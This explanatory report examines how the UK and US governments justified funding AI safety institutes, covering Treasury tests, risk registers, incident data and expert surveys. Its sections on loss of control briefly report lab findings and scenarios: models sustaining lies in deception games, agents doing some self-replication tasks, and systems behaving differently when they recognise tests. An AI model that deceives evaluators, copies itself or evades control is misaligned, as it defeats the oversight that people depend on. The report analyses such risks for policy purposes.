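# How governments justified funding AI safety institutes, 2023–2025

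## What AI safety institutes are and how public spending is normally justified

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches their risks. The UK and US governments announced the first two in November 2023, and by the following autumn Japan, Canada, Singapore, France and the European Union had institutes or similar bodies. Ministers gave several reasons for funding them. Some of the harms they cited had already happened, such as chatbots giving people biased advice, but the gravest were still hypothetical, such as someone building a chemical weapon with a model's help or an AI system escaping its operators' control.

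It is hard to justify spending to prevent an event that has no record of occurring. A transport ministry that wants money for crash barriers can count the deaths on a stretch of road and compare them with the deaths on a stretch that already has barriers. In 2023 nobody could do either for an AI catastrophe, so governments had to give other reasons for funding AI safety institutes. How good those reasons were depends partly on what the institutes do with the money, and partly on what a treasury or legislature would require of any other proposal.

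### What an institute does and does not do

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads breast scans. Models that led the field in 2023 no longer do, so a clean safety record for one generation of models is only weak evidence about the next. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, acknowledges that people dispute the term "frontier" and extends the institute's remit to narrow systems with a high potential for harm.

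Most of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model for expert-level help with chemistry, see whether it can assist a cyberattack, or let it carry out a long series of actions on its own. They might also try to trick it into answering a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The UK institute had covered all four areas by the time Araujo, Fort and Guest surveyed the field in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). At that point, the US institute had detailed plans but had published no account of its own testing, and Japan's institute intended to draw on evaluations done elsewhere.

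Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three are technical government bodies that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Unlike a medicines regulator, which can keep a drug off the market, the UK institute cannot keep a model off the market. The UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute would not declare any system safe, that its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it enforces the EU's AI law as well as evaluating models.

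An institute without legal powers needs developers to give it access to their models. Leading companies had promised the UK government priority access, and Araujo and colleagues suggest that the prospect of tougher rules helped institutes to negotiate. Negotiation seems to have worked, at least in Britain. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, no other independent body has matched the UK institute's access to models before release.

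The UK government said its institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That is a goal about information. A test result reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, for instance if a company strengthens a safeguard or a minister proposes a law. Valuing an institute therefore means valuing the better decisions that other people make because of it, which would be hard even if AI catastrophes were common.

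### From taskforce to institutes

The main dates are these:

- April 2023: Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to start it off.
- September 2023: The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, as ministers told Parliament in the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).
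- November 2023: Around the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (the "UK institute"), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (the "US institute") in the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Its home is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency.
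- February 2024: Japan founded its institute.
- May 2024: As a second summit opened in Seoul, the US commerce secretary announced plans for an international network of institutes, in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.
- February 2025: The UK institute became the AI Security Institute, a change that Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference.
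- June 2025: The Trump administration recast the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST, in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

The UK institute moved again in July 2026, when ministers divided DSIT's work among other departments and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

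The UK government originally justified funding its AI taskforce largely with an economic forecast. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, its April 2023 announcement, put economic growth and better public services first. Ministers cited research suggesting that wide adoption of the kind of AI the taskforce would work on could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Safety mattered mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. Five months later, when the taskforce already had a budget, the government emphasised catastrophic risk, describing the taskforce as a body that evaluates systems which could threaten public safety and global security.

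### How a spending case is normally tested

In the UK, Parliament authorises most spending each year by approving the Estimates, in which departments set out what they need. A closer examination usually takes place earlier, inside government. Every department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses its money. For the taskforce this was DSIT's permanent secretary. HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments* (2023) lists four tests that the accounting officer applies to a significant proposal:

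- Regularity: the spending has a legal basis, authority from Parliament and the Treasury, and room in the agreed budget.
- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's controls and expectations.
- Value for money: it is worth the cost to the public finances as a whole, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing.
- Feasibility: the government can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time.

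The lack of any past catastrophe does not affect the first two, but it makes value for money hard to judge, because the benefit of an institute is mostly the harm it prevents, and nobody can say how much harm would have occurred without it.

HM Treasury's guidance covers cases like this, though it was not written with AI in mind. When officials can identify the costs of an innovative proposal but struggle to quantify its benefits, they should admit the uncertainty and make the most plausible projection they can, preferably checking it by more than one method. If even that is impossible, they may simply establish the scale of the problem and examine why the proposed action should work at a tolerable cost. A minister's preference for the policy is not enough. This standard is fairly permissive, but officials cannot meet it by showing only that a danger is enormous, because they must also explain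 why the particular remedy should be effective.

The main rulebook, HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), adds that officials should weigh the chances of different degrees of success or failure. Novel or contentious schemes need the Treasury's explicit consent even when the sums are small. The accounting officer must also ensure that the department evaluates its work, so that ministers have grounds for continuing, changing or ending a policy. For a new kind of body, this evaluation may matter more than the initial check, because by then there is some work to examine.

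An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails a test first tries to redesign it. If that doesn't work, the officer asks the minister for a written direction, which is an order to go ahead regardless. Departments normally publish these directions and send copies to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and to the head of the National Audit Office, the independent body that audits government. The auditors can examine whether a department spent its money economically and effectively but, as HM Treasury notes, they may not question the merits of the policy's objectives. They could ask whether the UK institute tests models well for the price, but ministers and Parliament decide whether the government is right to worry about losing control of AI.

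The American process puts more of the argument in front of the legislature. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, and departments and agencies support it with budget justifications, documents that explain what they want money for and how they will measure the results. House and Senate committees study these documents and question officials at hearings. Congress then votes an appropriation, which is money granted by law. It can grant more than the president requested, or less, or nothing, so a large request does not show that Congress accepted the administration's reasons.

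US federal law requires agencies to state their performance goals in measurable form, but it lets the White House budget office approve a written description of success where numbers are not feasible. So the US, like the UK, leaves some room for programmes whose benefits are hard to count. People running such programmes can be tempted to count activity instead. An institute can easily report how many models it tested or how many guidelines it published, and Congress can check those figures, but they do not measure whether anyone is safer.

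### What different kinds of evidence can show

Anyone arguing for spending on prevention has to show both that a danger is serious and that the money would reduce it. Evidence that the danger is serious often doesn't help show that the money would reduce it.

Trials are the best evidence that a remedy works. In the main 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, researchers randomly assigned about 43,000 volunteers to two groups of roughly equal size, giving one the vaccine and the other a dummy injection. They counted 8 cases of the disease in the vaccinated group and 162 in the other, so the vaccine prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. A trial like this needs many cases and a comparison group. Governments cannot test AI safety institutes this way, because there is no identical world without the institutes and nobody can wait for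 catastrophes to happen in order to count them. Researchers can still run trials on smaller questions, such as whether a particular safeguard makes a model harder to misuse.

Incident rates show how often something goes wrong and how much damage it does. An engineer with a century of river levels can estimate how often the water will top a given height, and so what a flood wall is worth. The estimate gets worse if the river changes, for example because a town upstream has paved over its fields. A record with no incidents is stronger evidence of low risk the longer it runs. Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* clear years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If we rule out any value of *p* that would make the clear run less than 5% likely, we can rule out an annual chance above about 3% after a hundred clear years, but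 only above about 63% after three. The few quiet years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 were therefore weak evidence that catastrophe was unlikely, and no evidence that it was likely. The calculation also assumes a constant annual chance, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes so fast.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe robust evidence on some AI risks, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities and harms from AI-generated media. They say that for risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

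Modelling can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by combining the probabilities of smaller events that have. If a plant has two cooling pumps and each fails on one day in a hundred, both will fail on the same day about once in ten thousand days, provided the failures are independent. If a single flood can disable both pumps, the true probability is much higher, and the model will underestimate it unless it includes floods. This method is harder to apply to AI because few of the component probabilities are known.

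AI safety institutes mostly measure what models can do. These measurements can be solid evidence that a model could be used to cause harm, but they don't show how often harm will occur, which also depends on who wants to cause it and what else stands in their way. Finding a dangerous ability proves that the model has it, but a poor test can miss one. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, and that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

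Governments ask experts when they can't measure a risk directly. How far to trust an expert's probability depends on whether anyone has been able to check earlier ones. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, so they can adjust their forecasts until it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance. People who forecast an AI catastrophe get no such feedback. Expert opinion can still show that well-informed people take a danger seriously, and where and why they disagree, but it can't show that 5% is a better estimate than 0.5%.

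A government that lacks data on a risk can still argue by analogy. A town with no flood records, for example, may use those of a neighbour on a similar river, though the argument is only as good as the similarity. HM Treasury describes a narrower use for precedents. It mentions them, along with pilot studies, under feasibility, as grounds for confidence that the government can do what it proposes. The UK government said that it had modelled its 2023 AI taskforce on the success of the one that secured Covid-19 vaccines. The comparison is some reason to think that ministers could gather experts quickly and give them room to work, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

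## The risks governments cited and the lack of incident data

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government published its fullest account of what it feared from AI. The discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, covers what the most capable models could do and what might go wrong. It came with two annexes on risk. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws partly on intelligence assessments and covers only about two years. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, covers the period to 2030.

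Officials added a disclaimer that the discussion paper was not government policy, but they wrote near the start that the government believed more research into AI risk was needed, and they used the rest of the paper to explain why. Days later the government announced an institute to do that research, so the paper is close to a published statement of why the dangers justified an institute.

Some of the evidence in these papers concerns harm that had already happened. Some comes from laboratories, where researchers had got a system to do something worrying. The rest is extrapolation from trends or stories about possible futures. The mix varies a lot by risk.

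### The evidence for each risk

Of the risks governments cited, cyberattack had the best evidence. The UK government expected frontier AI to make existing cyber risks significantly worse by making attacks faster, more effective and larger in scale. Criminals were already using AI to run scams and steal login details, for instance by imitating voices their victims trusted. One of the sources is a news story about an American mother who got a scam call that used AI to imitate her daughter and fake a kidnapping.

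Some of the other evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Officials wrote that AI had helped to create viruses that change over time to avoid detection, but their sources are write-ups by security researchers who built such programs as demonstrations. Their example of malware that stays harmless until it finds its intended victim comes from a 2018 presentation at a security conference. To show what was at stake, they cited a hack of Ukraine's power grid and a ransomware attack on a supplier of NHS software. Both were conventional cyberattacks, so they show how much damage hackers can do but not how much AI adds. The government thought that current models gave attackers only limited help because the models often made things up, and it didn't know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end.

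In Annex B, officials used the vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, in which "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, "highly likely" means 80–90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The UK government expected digital risks to be the most probable and the most damaging up to 2025, but judged it unlikely that AI would fully automate computer hacking by then. These forecasts had dates and probabilities, so people could check them later, unlike almost everything else in the three papers.

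Officials based their concerns about biological and chemical weapons on laboratory work, and cited no attack in which a frontier model had helped. In some studies, chatbots had given instructions for acquiring biological and chemical materials. In others, researchers had connected language models to chemistry software and laboratory robots, which the models could then direct. The UK government acknowledged that nobody knew whether the models added anything to a web search, because no study had yet controlled for it. Such a study would give one group a model and another group only the web, then compare how far each got.

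The sourcing on biological risk was also thin. The UK government based five of its statements, including one that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, solely on an unpublished report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. In Annex B, the government judged it almost certain that the need for physical supplies would still hinder sophisticated terrorist attacks up to 2025, although it warned that the barriers to making such weapons had been falling. The case for concern about these weapons rested mostly on what later models might do.

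The main doubt about disinformation was how much difference AI would make. The UK government argued that cheap, realistic content would let more people run campaigns, and that messages tailored to individuals would be more persuasive than messages aimed at groups. It had experimental evidence for parts of this. In tests by GPT-3's developers, people correctly identified whether text from the larger models was machine-written only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often.

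These experiments show that models can write convincing text and shift the opinions people report, but not that anyone had used a model to change an election result. When officials wrote that AI was already aiding real campaigns, they cited a newspaper article about researchers' alarm over chatbots. They also conceded that disinformation written by humans was already cheap. If writing was only a small part of a campaign's cost, making it cheaper may have little effect.

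Loss of control was the most speculative of the four risks. The government said people might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, or the systems might actively seek influence. As evidence that people were already handing decisions to faulty systems, officials cited recommendation algorithms that increased the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients. Those harms were real, but they came from narrower systems that the paper mostly excluded, and they don't show that anyone was unable to switch the systems off.

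To seize influence, an AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to defeat people's countermeasures. On disposition, researchers had seen many systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory. On ability, they had found that models could keep up a lie in simple deception games, and that AI agents could do some of the tasks involved in copying themselves and surviving online, though no system could do all of them. The UK government concluded that existing abilities were not enough to pose a significant risk and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

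The UK Government Office for Science wrote in Annex A that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but noted that many experts thought the likelihood very low. This is a weak claim, because a government that can't rule out a threat might put its probability at one in ten or one in a million, and those estimates would justify very different budgets.

Annex A also contains five scenarios for 2030. In one, developers release powerful AI agents that anyone can download, and intelligence services start to notice terrorist groups trying to use them to make biological weapons. In another, a company launches a system that it calls artificial general intelligence, and evaluators can't tell whether the system behaves differently because it recognises their tests. In a third, AI disappoints its investors. Officials worked with over 30 experts to build the scenarios,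 combining different assumptions about factors such as capability, safety and international relations. They stressed that the scenarios are not predictions, and they deliberately left out largely benign futures, so the serious problems in all five are not evidence that such problems are likely. The scenarios are more useful for checking whether a policy would still make sense if the future differed from what ministers expected.

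### How the National Risk Register treats AI

The UK already had a method for comparing dangers as different as floods and terrorism. Officials assess them in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish an external version, the *National Risk Register*. The 2023 edition covers 89 risks. For each one, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the event excluding highly unlikely variations.

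They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for an attack. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. They also score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine these into a single impact score, which is kept separate from the likelihood score. The table gives the likelihood scale and two of the impact measures.

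| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A pandemic, for example, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The top likelihood score starts at 25% because everything in the register is fairly improbable. In Annex B, intelligence analysts called fully automated hacking by 2025 "unlikely", but an attack they describe that way would get the highest likelihood score in the register.

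AI received no score in 2023. The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Officials discussed AI alongside chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, national security or people's way of life. They accepted, however, that AI had both acute and chronic implications. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though it could make accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation worse.

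The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) still sets chronic risks apart because, it says, they are systemic and enduring, which makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective. The government had set up a separate process for these risks, and in July 2025 it published some of the results in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud and cyberattacks, and notes that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It contains no score for likelihood or impact. The first mitigation it lists is the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute.

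Loss of control has had an even less settled place in the national register. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that ministers kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. That July, the government added seven risks to the register, including several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) described the change as a response to threats at a time when AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

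A risk can be included in the register without a precedent. Britain has never had a total failure of its national electricity transmission system, but officials still score that risk because engineers know a good deal about how the parts of a grid fail. AI is harder to score. Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it, so officials would need to know the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of about five, and expert estimates vary much more than that. To write a reasonable worst-case scenario, officials would also have to decide which scenarios are too improbable to include, and people disagree about how probable the AI scenarios are. If the danger comes from models that won't be built for another decade, it also falls outside the two-year and five-year windows.

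The impact scale also has a top score for deaths that covers everything above 1,000, so an accident that killed 2,000 people and an event that killed everyone would get the same score for deaths. Some people think governments should fund AI safety because a small chance of an enormous loss is worth reducing, but the register's scores cannot reflect that argument. The register helps emergency planners decide what to prepare for, as intended, but ministers could not have used it to show that AI deserved more money than pandemics or floods.

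### What incident databases count

Two well-known public records of harm from AI existed between 2023 and 2025. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects reports that people submit, most of them news stories. Editors decide whether each report describes a harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and group reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in late 2023. It uses software to search the world's news for AI incidents and for hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

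Both are useful for finding out what kinds of thing go wrong, but not how often, because calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of people using a system or the number of decisions it makes. If the press reports 100 incidents one year and 150 the next while the number of users triples, reports per user fall by half. Aviation safety is easier to measure because airlines must report certain incidents and there are records of how many flights take place.

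The incident count isn't reliable either. Journalists are more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than a loan application that an algorithm wrongly rejected, and the rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. When AI is in the news, editors run more stories about it, so the count can rise even if incidents haven't become more common. Stories in widely read languages are also easier to find.

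The databases filled up with faked images, scams, wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and crashes of self-driving cars, which is roughly what one would expect given how people were using AI. They contained no catastrophes because none had happened, but databases based on press reports would also tend to miss the early signs of one. If a company notices that someone is asking its model for help with a weapon and closes the account, or if a model misbehaves in a private test, journalists hear about it only if the company tells them. Nuclear regulators learn a lot from minor faults that might have led to an accident, but no comparable system existed for AI. In 2024 a House of Lords committee noted the lack of agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk.

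### What a few years without a catastrophe can show

There was one relevant number, which was zero. The formula given earlier for a run of clear years leads to a simple rule for how much that zero can show. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest annual chance *p* that is still compatible with *n* clear years satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

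After three years without a catastrophe, such as 2023 to 2025, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/3, or an average of one catastrophe a year. At that rate, some years would have two or more catastrophes and others none, which is why the upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe in any single year is the 63% given earlier. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only average rates above one a year, which almost nobody was proposing.

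Counting uses of AI instead of years doesn't change the limit. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would put it at 3 in a billion per conversation. If those conversations took place over three years, there were a third of a billion a year, and multiplying the two figures again gives a limit of one catastrophe a year.

For an accident that the National Risk Register assesses over five years, it would take about 52 years without one to rule out the register's top likelihood band, about 290 to show that the five-year chance was below 5%, and about 7,500 to show that it belonged in the lowest band. Records for dams and chemical plants do not go back 7,500 years either, so engineers have to rely on modelling.

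Three years without a catastrophe don't settle disagreements between experts about the risk. If one expert puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, the first would expect three clear years with a probability of about 97%, and the second with a probability of 99.97%. The three clear years therefore favour the second expert by a factor of only 1.03, and the two can still disagree by a factor of a hundred without ignoring the evidence.

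The record is even less informative if the risk is changing. If the annual chance of a catastrophe was 0.5% in 2023 and doubled every year, the chance of having none from 2023 through 2025 would still be about 97%, but the annual chance would reach 16% by 2028. The risk could also fall if safeguards improved faster than models did.

### Whether governments should wait for incidents

A sceptic could argue that these were weak grounds for spending public money, since ministers could justify funding protection against almost any danger by saying that nobody can rule it out. Governments had data on the harm from some other dangers, including chronic ones. The UK government's 2023 register estimated that drug-resistant infections, a chronic risk like AI, were killing 7,600 people a year in the UK.

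Three years without an incident are almost no evidence that the risk was low, so they don't show that the money was wasted. A sceptic can still fairly say that ministers were responsible for showing that the risk was high and had not done so.

The opposite view is that prevention has to start before any incident occurs, because the first one might do irreversible harm and because it takes years to hire and train people who can test AI. The UK government took this position in its discussion paper, saying that it was dealing with the risks "rather than waiting for them to transpire" and that they needed more research regardless of their likelihood. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on poor evidence and waiting for better evidence.

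Most kinds of spending can't be justified "regardless of likelihood". Suppose a catastrophe would cost £50 billion, which is within the register's top band. Spending £100 million, the taskforce's initial funding, would break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If the chance was 10%, the taskforce would have to remove only a fiftieth of the risk. If it was 0.5%, the taskforce would have to remove two-fifths, which would be hard for a body that can't stop a company from releasing a model. If it was 0.1%, even removing the risk entirely would not be worth the money unless the catastrophe would cost more than £100 billion.

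The phrase is easier to defend when it is used to justify research, because research can help establish how likely the danger is. Even someone who thinks the danger is probably small may find a modest sum for research worthwhile, if the findings could change what the government or the companies do next. This reasoning supports starting an institute, but not continuing to increase its budget regardless of what it finds.

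In Annex A, the UK government warned that it would be inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable future risks if that meant neglecting clear near-term ones, and said that work on today's harms would help prepare for some later ones. This reasoning fits cyberattacks and scams well, because they happen often and most are small enough for a government to learn from them and adjust. It fits biological weapons and loss of control less well, because the first serious incident could be catastrophic. The argument against waiting is most persuasive for these risks, but the government also had the least evidence of its own about them, so it relied heavily on expert judgement.

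## Expert statements and AI developers' warnings as evidence

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute in a speech at the Royal Society. He argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). As evidence, he cited the worries of people who knew the technology, including some who were selling it, but he gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was.

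### How the warnings reached government

The first big warning of 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March. Its signers asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of modern AI, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded.

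On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could go quite wrong, and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. On 24 May Sunak met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentions risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three executives also agreed to work closely with the £100 million taskforce.

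On 30 May all three company heads signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is a stronger claim, because the signers had agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority but not on how likely extinction was.

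Sunak quoted the sentence in full in October and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. He also said that some experts thought extinction would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He argued that AI companies were the only ones testing their models, that they were competing to build the best ones quickly, and that the public shouldn't rely on them "marking their own homework". It was consistent for him to believe developers who said their products might be dangerous without trusting them to check that those products were safe, because people usually have more reason to hide a fault than to invent one.

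The summit's text was milder. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They didn't mention extinction or cite any experts. A government worried only about very large cyberattacks could sign that, which may be why the US, China and India all did. The signatories did conclude that understanding the risks was especially urgent, and they put public sector capability and scientific research on their agenda.

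The warnings seem to have changed the purpose of the British funding more than they prompted it. Ministers had announced the first £100 million in April, after the open letter but mainly on economic grounds. By October Sunak was describing the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. He also accepted the signers' concerns but not their proposals. The March signers wanted a pause and Altman wanted licences, whereas Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate, and the body he set up couldn't block a model's release. Signing either statement did not mean endorsing an AI safety institute.

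### What signatures can show

The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) put the number of signers in May at over 350, but nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined, so the share who signed is unknown. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with two signers, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had not signed. Not all the signers were AI experts. The organisers' list separates "AI Scientists" from "Other Notable Figures", who include a congressman, a climate scientist and Bill Gates.

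A statement is also stronger evidence if its signers reached their views separately. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is serious, and that an expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it is serious and 20% of the time if it isn't. One warning multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, raising them from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. Three independent warnings multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising the probability to about 39%. If the second and third experts are only repeating the first, the probability stays at about 4%.

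The warnings of 2023 were not independent of one another. The March letter cited the laboratories' acknowledgement of risk as part of its evidence. Sunak then cited both the laboratories' warnings and a statement signed by their heads. Bengio and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed both the letter and the statement. Ministers later chose Bengio to lead a scientific report on AI, telling the UK Parliament that he was one of the "Godfathers of AI". This overlap doesn't make the experts wrong, but a minister who treated each document as new evidence would have counted some of the same people several times.

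### What happened when researchers asked everyone

A survey records how many people were asked as well as how many answered. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Sunak could not have used the results, because the survey closed two days before his speech and was published in January 2024. However, a smaller 2022 edition had produced much the same median estimates of extinction risk.

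Each respondent got one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with the choice made at random.

| What is the probability that… | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause this outcome? | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

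These answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI advances of any kind, because the second includes the first. Yet the people who considered only loss of control gave higher probabilities on average. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

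Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues expect any such effect to be smaller among AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but they don't rule it out.

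A more common complaint is that worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but it also means that much of the expert opinion came from people who said they had hardly considered the subject.

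Estimates of p(doom), slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe, vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% (LeCun) through about 50% (Hinton) to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard method for producing such a figure, so each one reflects a person's own assumptions about matters such as how fast AI will advance and how well governments will cope. The survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them, and a survey at one point in time can't show which.

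### What forecasters made of it

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that compared their predictions with those of trained forecasters. The 169 participants included specialists in AI or other threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics, mostly over short periods. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others.

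Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The definition of extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

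Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by predictions so far ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the forecasting questions that would most change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

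The experts were not a random sample either. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader quotes the full report as finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. Another reader points out that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

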